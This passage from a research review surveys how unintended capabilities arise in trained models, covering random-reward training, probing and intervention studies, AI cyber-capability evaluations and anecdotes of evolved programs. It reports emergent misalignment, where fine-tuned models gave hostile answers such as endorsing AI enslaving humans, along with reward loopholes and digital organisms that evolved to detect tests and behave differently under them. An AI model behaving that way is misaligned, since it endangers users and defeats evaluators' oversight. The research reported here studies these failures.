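Random rewards can also improve models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. When the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different without the instruction.

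As with the "Okay" cue, the methods or answers behind the improvement must already have been in the weights, because random rewards contain no information about mathematics. This makes random rewards a useful control for other experiments. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct answers raised the MATH-500 score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

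Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its answers to seemingly unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new requests. It also began to give hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions. In some, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in one, it recommended a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband.

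Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They report that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones.

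Three controls narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough. Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code did not become misaligned either when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example for teaching. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained ten models on insecure code with different seeds and six for each control, so a single unlucky run cannot explain the difference.

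The teaching control is especially informative because it used the same code, so the difference in results came from whether the request gave an innocent reason for it. Betley and colleagues suggest that models pick up the apparent intent behind the answers they train on. If so, the data contained a hidden requirement, because a model that represents the writer as malicious can predict insecure code better.

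Other data have similar effects. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and asked it to continue number sequences, then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy on about 15,000 of the sequences. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. This copy gave misaligned answers, mainly to questions formatted like the training examples. Other researchers got misalignment rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

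*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment by weakening the safety training that developers add after pretraining. But Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model that had never had such training. It was much more common after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code, although the researchers had to pose the questions inside a programming task and advise caution about the exact figures. The loss of safety training may contribute, but it cannot be the only cause.

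A second explanation is that many kinds of harmful output depend on the same internal features, and that training on insecure code strengthens one of these, which then affects answers on other subjects. Researchers at several organisations have found candidate features, including a "toxic persona" feature, and have reduced misalignment by suppressing them. If this explanation is right, the feature is instrumental because it lowers the loss on insecure code, and the hostile answers to other questions are by-products that the fine-tuning never scored.

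### Models that describe their own habits

Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident while working on an earlier study, *Tell me about yourself* (2025), which reported that models can describe habits they acquired in fine-tuning without being told about them. In a presentation, the researchers recount that they asked the model trained on insecure code whether it was aligned with human values, and it answered "No".

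That answer might show that the model has some information about its own behaviour, or it might be another of the many hostile answers the model now gives. A morally neutral habit would make a better test, because describing it accurately would not also be a way of misbehaving.

Training can also reward self-description directly. *Looking Inward* (2024) fine-tuned models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did, and their predictions adapted when the researchers changed the models' behaviour. This is good evidence that models can use information about themselves that is not available to other models. But the objective scored the predictions, so accurate self-prediction was a required capability in that experiment, whereas training in *Tell me about yourself* did not reward models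 for describing the habit.

The shared-feature explanation might also cover the unrewarded case. If fine-tuning strengthens a general trait that pretraining has already linked to the words people use for it, the model could describe the habit without further training. One way to test this would be to change the wording of the description while holding the habit fixed.

### Welcome and unwelcome side effects

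An accident is "happy" if someone welcomes the result, regardless of how it arose. R1-Zero's training produced both welcome and unwelcome results. The model checked its own work more, but it also tended to mix English and Chinese in the same solution, which made its reasoning hard to read. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, left maths performance about the same and slightly lowered performance on code.

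The same process can help one model and harm another. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B largely by strengthening its code reasoning, which happened to work well. A version of OLMo2 also wrote code often, in 98% of its responses, but it was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Rewarding this model for boxed answers or for wrong answers made it worse. When Shao and colleagues also required responses to contain no Python, the same two rewards improved it by 8.9 and 5.5 points.

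Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also spread good behaviour. Betley and colleagues describe later research in which further fine-tuning on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment, even when the examples came from a different narrow subject. Developers who want a little training to have broad benefits rely on the same tendency.

Researchers tend to report welcome surprises as new abilities and unwelcome ones as safety problems, often in separate papers. Anyone who wants to know how often training produces behaviour nobody asked for needs to count both.

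## Looking inside trained networks

Researchers can examine the numbers a network calculates as it processes an input, instead of changing the training and testing the result from outside. These numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay the same. Activations can help distinguish an instrumental capability from a by-product. Information in the network is probably lowering the loss if the network uses it to make the predictions scored during training, but it can't be if no later calculation uses it.

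A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations. If it works on new inputs, the activations contain that fact in some form. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene by changing the activations as the network runs and checking whether the output changes. An intervention shows only what the finished network uses, so it can't rule out that the information first appeared as a by-product and acquired a use later.

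### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "C5".

In games it had not seen, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this. When the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

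They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares. On an untrained copy of the network, the same kind of probe misclassified 26%. This control matters because even random weights pass on some information about the moves, and a powerful probe might partly reconstruct the board from it.

Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, did much worse, with error rates above 20%. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) examined the same weights and found that linear probes work if they predict the current player's and the opponent's discs instead of black and white discs. A linear probe can't convert "current player's" into "black" because that requires combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is. A failed probe is therefore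 weak evidence that the information is missing.

To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues picked one square and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different state for it. They repeated the adjustment in the later layers because the network otherwise partly undid it. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked on positions that no legal game can reach, reducing the average from 2.59 mistakes to 0.06.

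Tracking the board is therefore an instrumental capability. Training scored only the network's predictions, but those predictions depend on tracking the board. Li and colleagues also measured which squares influenced each prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In a network trained on championship games, where players were trying to win, many other squares also influenced the predictions.

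In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and found that all of them had learned the layout of the board, with very similar internal features. The result therefore doesn't seem to be peculiar to one network.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains why behaviour alone is not enough to establish which rule a network uses. If a network correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs, its behaviour may fit both a rule about ear shape and a rule about pupil shape. Budding argues that a network has "tacit knowledge" of a rule only if the rule describes an internal structure that helps to cause its behaviour. In one experiment she discusses, researchers edited a language model to associate the Eiffel Tower with Berlin instead of Paris. The edited model then described walking past the Brandenburg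 Gate on the way to the tower.

### The sentiment neuron

In an older example, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a network trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which is usually one character. The network summarised the text so far in 4,096 numbers, and one of these tracked whether the review was favourable. Using that number alone, a classifier labelled 92.30% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096.

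When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive value, the network generated favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at a negative value, it generated mostly unfavourable ones, so the network used the information when it generated text.

They did not know why the unit had developed, but thought that tracking sentiment probably helps with prediction. Suppose a review has reached "I was very", and the next word is equally likely to be "pleased" or "disappointed". A network that has tracked the reviewer's opinion can reduce its loss on that word by one bit. They also suggested that the architecture, which updates each unit separately, may make a network more likely to store a concept in one unit. If both suggestions are right, tracking sentiment was instrumental to prediction, but storing it in a single unit was a by-product of the architecture.

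### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, describes the main experiment. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It could have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only at the last word. But the researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break. (A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers isolate with a second network and interpret from the text that triggers it.)

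Suppressing those two features and adding one for "green" changed the ending, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined, perhaps because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

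Next-token prediction can reward this kind of planning. The middle of a line of verse usually leads up to the rhyme, so a model that has already guessed the rhyme can predict the words before it more accurately.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied a simpler case. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article is "an", because the noun that follows will be "accountant". The smallest Qwen-3 models always produced "a", but the model with 14 billion weights got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Removing the features for the coming noun made "an" less likely in these cases, and strengthening those features in models that had failed made "an" more likely.

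"Latent Planning Emerges with Scale" argues that a probe can't establish that a model is planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output far in advance even though the model has planned nothing. The paper therefore counts a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that both causes the later word and influences the words leading up to it. In rhyming couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom shaped the line towards it.

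The clearest example of unused information comes from *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), which compared models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme far better than a probe at the first word of the next line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a poem that had a different rhyme. This changed up to 63% of the endings to the other rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but almost none in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which were still relying on the last word of the first line.

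The rhyme information at the line break seems to be unused in two of the three models, even though all three use the rhyme itself. It may be there only because the network gathers information from recent words at that position. Whether something counts as a by-product can therefore depend on whether we mean the capability or one copy of the information behind it.

An intervention with no effect can also mislead. Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma to attention heads that carry information about the rhyme to the line break. Replacing the output of the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but replacing the top five changed 46% of the endings. Someone who tested the heads one at a time might have concluded that none of them contributed.

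Jacopin looked for planning in four smaller models, with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion weights. Steering them towards another rhyme worked only immediately before the rhyming word, which fits improvisation better than planning. A word injected at the line break usually became the first word of the new line and left the rhyme unchanged. Replacing all the activations at the line break produced the other rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. Jacopin thinks these results limit the original finding but don't refute it, since the models were much smaller than Claude and the tools for finding features were less powerful.

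*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive and reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. It looks at the end of the first line for information about the rhyme. That region may include the rhyming word as well as the line break, so some of the disagreement may be about where planning happens. Size alone can't explain planning at the line break, since Gemma-3-27B does it and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't.

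### Can models detect changes to their own activations?

Language models often describe their own thoughts, but they may be imitating descriptions in their training text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested Anthropic's models by changing their internal states and asking them about the change. For example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on ordinary text. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

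When Lindsey injected a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named it about 20% of the time. In the capital-letters example, Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. This influence must not run through words the model has already written. The model must also internally represent being in that state, rather than just have an impulse to say a word such as "shouting". Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition. He also warns that the mechanism may be shallow and narrow, that the models may invent the other details they report,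 and that ordinary use doesn't involve injecting concepts into a model.

Even with no false alarms, a 20% detection rate makes a model's negative answers nearly useless, though its positive answers would always be right. If half the trials contain an injected thought, a negative answer only lowers the chance of an injection from 50% to 44%. Detecting injected thoughts therefore hardly counts as a capability if a capability has to be reliable.

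*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigated where the ability comes from in models with public weights. With standard prompts, Gemma3-27B detected some of the injected concepts and gave no false positives. The base model answered "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not a concept had been injected, so it could not tell the difference. Results also depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked for a story about an AI reporting its internal state, for example, the model reported thoughts nobody had injected.

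The developers of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, published checkpoints from each stage of training. The ability appeared after preference training, in which the model sees a better and a worse response to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses had not produced it. In the researchers' own training runs, training on both responses raised the detection rate to 14.4 percentage points above the false-positive rate, but the detection rate was 13.5 points below it when they trained only on the better responses. Examples on any one subject were enough to produce some of the ability.

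The study also found a likely mechanism, in which some features promote the answer "no" by default and various unusual activations suppress them. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. Training had apparently taught the model to deny having thoughts, which hid some of what it could do.

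Nobody had injected concepts during training, so detecting them cannot have earned any reward. Described this way, the ability is a by-product, like Othello-GPT's skill with impossible positions. But the same mechanism may be useful in ordinary text. Lindsey put the unrelated word "bread" into a model's response, and the model later described it as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. If models use such checks to keep their responses consistent, training may have rewarded them. Researchers could test this by disabling the mechanism and measuring whether ordinary performance gets worse.

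### Good predictions without the underlying law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) provide some of the strongest evidence that good predictions don't imply a good model of the world. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1.

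They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that described them, they found a different, nonsensical one for each sample of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

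The training data barely reveal a small planet's mass, because the mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit. Learning it would therefore do little to improve a network's predictions of position. This could explain errors about mass, but not the network's failure to recover the effect of distance. The proofs that capable agents contain world models don't rule out such a failure, since they concern agents that pursue many long-range goals.

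Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. They gave each board position a random label, fine-tuned the networks on small sets of labelled games, and looked at the labels they predicted for other games. A network that relies on the board should treat two games alike if they reach the same position and distinguish them if they reach different positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating games with the same position alike and 0.62 for distinguishing games with different positions. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84.

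The pretrained networks tended to confuse positions that allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstruction often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. They concluded that the networks often recover "enough of" the board to calculate the next move.

This is compatible with what Li and colleagues found. Their interventions show that a network uses its record of the board to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks rely on the board when they learn something new. Even Li and colleagues' best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, or roughly one per board. An instrumental representation only needs to be accurate enough to serve the training objective, so it may be of little help when developers try to co-opt it for another task.

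### Unified models and patchworks

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which holds that networks often track real regularities but in disconnected pieces. Freeborn's *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* gives three reasons to expect this. A large network can fit the same data in many ways, including many patchworks. Gradient descent makes small improvements, so it tends to find local solutions first. Once a patchwork fits the training data, the loss creates no pressure to replace it.

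According to Freeborn, forming a unified model generally requires both sustained pressure towards simplicity and a simple regularity that the network can represent. The networks that learned modular addition as rotation had both, with weight decay supplying the pressure. He cites evidence that language models, by contrast, do ordinary arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". For example, some neurons respond when a number falls within a certain range.

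Freeborn presents this as a tendency, and some small networks did learn modular addition without weight decay. His third reason also seems weaker for language models in pretraining, which rarely reach the lowest possible loss and keep training on new text. A better method for addition would still improve their predictions, though perhaps too little to replace a set of adequate tricks.

A patchwork of local pieces can still have the right global property. Freeborn trained a network of 4,481 weights on a formula that defines a doughnut-shaped surface. Each training example gave only the formula's value at a single point, and training never scored the hole directly. The network learned a surface made of small flat pieces, but it had one hole, like the original. A surface that follows a doughnut closely enough will normally have a hole, so the hole looks more like an implied property than luck.

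If a skill is made up of separate parts, those parts may have different origins. Training could have favoured the parts of a model's arithmetic that help with dates and prices, while other parts are by-products. Testing one part with a probe or intervention isn't enough to decide how to describe the rest.

### Can developers remove a skill without affecting others?

Even if a capability is a by-product, it can be difficult for developers to delete it and keep everything else. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found two reasons for this in *On the creation of narrow AI*.

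Skills can depend on one another. One experiment trained small networks on strings of bits that included four switches. With one switch on, a network had to say whether a certain group of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. With all four on, it had to do this for all 16 bits in the four groups. Of 40 networks trained on both the one-switch and four-switch problems, 27 learned the four-switch problem. None of the 40 trained only on the four-switch problem learned it, even with the same total number of examples.

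The networks probably learned to solve the four-bit problems first and then combined the answers. They failed without training on these simpler skills, which an engineer who cared only about the 16-bit problem might have considered unnecessary. The researchers caution that the task is contrived and that developers can train many specialised systems on narrow data. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

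The second reason is that skills share neurons. The researchers trained networks on two separate families of these problems, then tried to keep only one skill by deleting the neurons that mattered least to it and briefly retraining. The networks could often still recover some of the unwanted skill. The two skills were much more entangled with some random seeds than with others. When the researchers first trained the network with a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero, they could remove the unwanted skill and keep the other.

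They also tried to reduce the language model Llama-3.2-1B to a smaller model for Python code. Deleting neurons at random and then retraining somewhat worked about as well as doing the same with the neurons that seemed least important for Python. This suggests that the model had no separate set of Python neurons, at least none that their method could identify. They didn't measure how much of the model's other knowledge survived.

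These results make it harder to test whether a capability is a by-product by removing it and checking the training loss. If the loss rises after researchers delete some neurons, they may have damaged a useful skill that relied on the same neurons. If the loss doesn't rise, other neurons may have taken over. Editing one piece of information, as Li and colleagues did with a single Othello square, is more precise, but researchers must first know how the network represents it.

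A skill that can't be removed cleanly may still be a by-product, just as a spandrel is a by-product of arches but can't be removed without them. Whether the skill is a by-product depends on whether the shared neurons developed because of it or because of another skill. Finding out may require retraining the network without the data that reward the other skill. Entanglement varies with the random seed, so developers might be able to remove a skill from one network but not from another trained the same way.

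## Reports from deployed systems and collections of anecdotes

Researchers ran most of the experiments described so far to find out where a capability came from. Developers and users of deployed systems often come across capabilities they weren't looking for. Their reports are valuable because they cover the largest models, which hardly anyone can afford to train twice. But these reports are much better evidence that a system has a capability than of how it got it.

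### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Largely because of these skills, Anthropic gave access only to organisations that could use the model to protect important software.

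Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities. They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, and say that the improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted release, also attributes the capabilities to the model's coding and reasoning skills.

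Finding a flaw is a different skill from turning it into a working attack. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working attacks from a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Memorisation can't explain how the model found flaws that nobody had described, although it may have read about many similar ones.

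The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts.

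Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, so the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combines about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

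It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a code library whose maintainers had reportedly already checked it with other AI tools.

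### Did the skill come from general training?

The word "explicitly" in Anthropic's statement leaves open the possibility that the model learned security skills indirectly. The web contains plenty of security advice, bug reports and repaired code, and pretraining would have scored the model on whatever part of this was in the corpus. Training on ordinary programming tasks also rewards a model for finding errors in code. People can easily drop the qualification when repeating the statement. According to the article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks, which is a stronger claim than the original.

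Anthropic has made the stronger claim about other models. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), it says that it intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on security tasks, and had done the same with the previous model, Opus 4.8. Comparing the two is close to a natural experiment, because neither had targeted security training and Opus 5 was much better at programming and reasoning. The table shows their results from the Opus 5 *System Card* (2026), together with those of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

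| Model | Share of about 830 software targets in which it found a flaw | Targets it fully exploited | Success rate at exploiting known Firefox flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 80% | 13 | 88.4% |

Opus 5 found flaws in twice as many targets as Opus 4.8, and its success rate on Firefox was about six times as high. This supports Anthropic's explanation for the skill at finding flaws and for much of the skill at exploiting them. But the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since Anthropic changed other things between the two models, and Opus 5's pretraining data may have included more about security.

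It is harder to explain why Opus 5 was so far behind Mythos 5 at exploitation. The two were almost equal at finding flaws, and Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests and ahead on some. Mythos 5 may have had training that Opus 5 lacked, or exploitation may depend on abilities that the general tests miss. Anthropic may also have deliberately limited Opus 5's exploitation skills. ITPro reports that the company experimented with reducing the security skills of an earlier model, Opus 4.7, during training. The gap also depends on the test. AISI found that early versions of Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks.

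In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete, measured by how long human experts need for them, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software engineering in general, results from the evaluation group METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months. We would expect similar rates if security skill came with programming skill, but also if companies were training for both. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software flaws, according to SecurityBrief Asia, so similar skills in later OpenAI models may be intended.

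Finding flaws is probably an instrumental capability, because it helps a model write and repair code, which training rewards. Exploiting flaws seldom helps with ordinary programming. Skill at exploiting them could be a by-product of coding and reasoning, or a hidden requirement if the training data included enough security material. "Lucky outcome" fits poorly because several successive models had this skill and it grew with their general ability, though Anthropic hasn't reported training Mythos Preview again with a different random seed.

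Independent testers can measure how good a deployed model is, but they can't determine how it became so good because they can't inspect the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 both describe the data only as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, other datasets and text generated by other models. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's general gains to advances by its human researchers, but keeps the details private.

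### Vision tasks in a video generator

Google's Veo 3 generates short videos from a text instruction and, optionally, a starting image. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave it tasks that normally require specialised vision software, such as taking a photograph and producing a video in which the outlines of the objects appear. They generated 18,384 videos to assess its performance qualitatively on 62 tasks and quantitatively on seven.

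On the best of ten attempts, Veo 3 scored 0.77 out of 1 at detecting edges, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system. It scored 0.74 at marking out separate objects, about the same as Google's image editor Nano Banana. It solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, while its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14%.

Given ten attempts per maze, a model that solved any maze about one time in seven would solve roughly 78% of them, so the maze result alone doesn't establish a reliable capability. A language model also rewrites the user's instruction before Veo 3 receives it, and could contribute to the solution. Wiedemer and colleagues tested the system as a whole, but found that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes and some other tasks from the image alone.

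The researchers describe these as tasks that Veo 3 wasn't explicitly trained for. Separating objects is still likely to be instrumental to generating video. When a dog runs past a fence, the dog's pixels move together and the fence's stay still, so a model that can tell them apart will generate a more accurate video. It's less clear whether solving mazes is instrumental. Tracking a path through open space may help with many ordinary scenes, but online videos also include puzzle games and recordings of people solving mazes. Outsiders can't tell how many of the training videos showed the tasks in the study, because they don't have access to them.

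### The translations in PaLM's training data

In one well-known case, researchers did have access to the training data. PaLM, the Google language model that succeeded at Word in Context, could also translate between many languages. Its developers had not deliberately included the paired sentences normally used to train translation systems, so the ability seemed to come from training on each language separately.

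In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched PaLM's training data for passages that contained more than one language, then checked whether sentences in one language were translations of sentences in the other. About 1.4% of the passages contained two languages, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation. This amounted to more than 30 million translated pairs, in at least 44 languages. Languages with more text in the corpus generally had more translated pairs.

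The passages also led to better prompts. Where translations had labels, the labels often gave a language's name in that language, such as "Français" instead of "French". Using such labels in prompts without examples improved PaLM's translations out of English.

The researchers trained smaller models with and without the bilingual text to measure how much it mattered. Removing it made translation substantially worse, though less so in larger models.

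Translation was therefore a hidden requirement. Next-token prediction rewarded it in these passages, as it had in the stray translations in GPT-2's corpus.

The removal experiment doesn't show how much PaLM itself depended on bilingual text. PaLM had 540 billion weights, far more than the models in the experiment, and nobody retrained it without that text. Since removing the text mattered less in larger models, a model as large as PaLM might have learned to translate fairly well from separate texts in each language. That ability would still need an explanation.

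The translated pairs were also hard to notice. Although the developers had chosen the corpus's sources themselves, finding the pairs took a dedicated search. They appeared in one passage out of 300, which was enough to teach the skill. A developer's sincere statement that a model had no training in some skill is therefore weak evidence about the training data unless someone has searched it.

### Unexpected ways to meet an objective

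Many stories about surprising AI systems involve digital evolution, in which a program copies candidate designs with random changes, scores them, and makes more copies of those that score highest. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of these stories.

In one anecdote from the early 1990s, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of moving over land, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. They evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. Some turned somersaults to keep going. Sims had to give each creature time to fall before he started measuring. Petr Krcah had similar trouble when he tried to evolve jumping. He first scored the height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures became towers. He then scored how high the lowest block rose, and got creatures shaped like a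 pole with a heavy head, which flipped over so that their foot ended up in the air.

These are reward loopholes, ways to score well without doing what the designer wanted. The creatures surprised Sims, but his objective rewarded falling over because it measured speed, which falling produced. By contrast, Othello-GPT's skill with impossible positions did not improve its score. Designers can close a loophole by changing the score, as Sims and Krcah did, but they can't remove a by-product as directly because the score never depended on it.

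Sometimes the data make an intended capability unnecessary. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. The researchers had accidentally presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could score perfectly by eating every other object, without learning anything about the objects. This stopped working once the researchers randomised the order.

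Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms that copied themselves, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms' copying rates rose anyway. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying. He hadn't intended to select for this ability, but fast mutants needed it to survive his tests.

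When Ofria made the test inputs resemble those in the normal environment, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then copy itself faster. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

In a story from a 1997 university class, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One student entered a neural network whose output format happened to let it choose extremely distant squares. This ability was a real by-product of the format, present whether or not it was useful in the game. Evolution then favored very distant moves, which often won because the opposing programs ran out of memory trying to represent the larger board. Biologists would call the ability a spandrel that became an exaptation.

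### Surprises in reinforcement learning

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the collection to machine learning more broadly. Its 26 anecdotes represent the work of over 100 researchers, and 16 are newly documented accounts from the scientists themselves. The paper concentrates on surprises that arose while people were working on something else, and mostly leaves out tests staged to provoke a particular kind of misbehaviour.

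The collection begins with a famous move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a type of move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn to use it only on the third or fourth. Some viewers thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. The move turned out to be excellent, and strong players now regard it as reasonable.

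Nobody had taught AlphaGo to play that move, but its training rewarded winning, and good moves help to win. The move was therefore instrumental, and it was surprising because of what human players believed about Go. It still shows that an objective can favour strategies absent from human practice. Dharna and colleagues use it, along with other cases, to argue that trained systems can do more than fill in gaps between examples they have seen, at least when they learn from reward.

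A later program, AlphaGo Zero, provides some evidence about the role of luck. David Silver, who helped create both programs, recalls that over 40 days of self-play it rediscovered the standard corner sequences people had developed over centuries. It later abandoned some of them for its own, which professionals now study. When human players and a program arrive at the same sequences independently, the rules of Go are a better explanation than the accidents of either history. The sequences that only the program found might depend more on chance, but checking this would require several training runs.

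### What anecdotes can and can't establish

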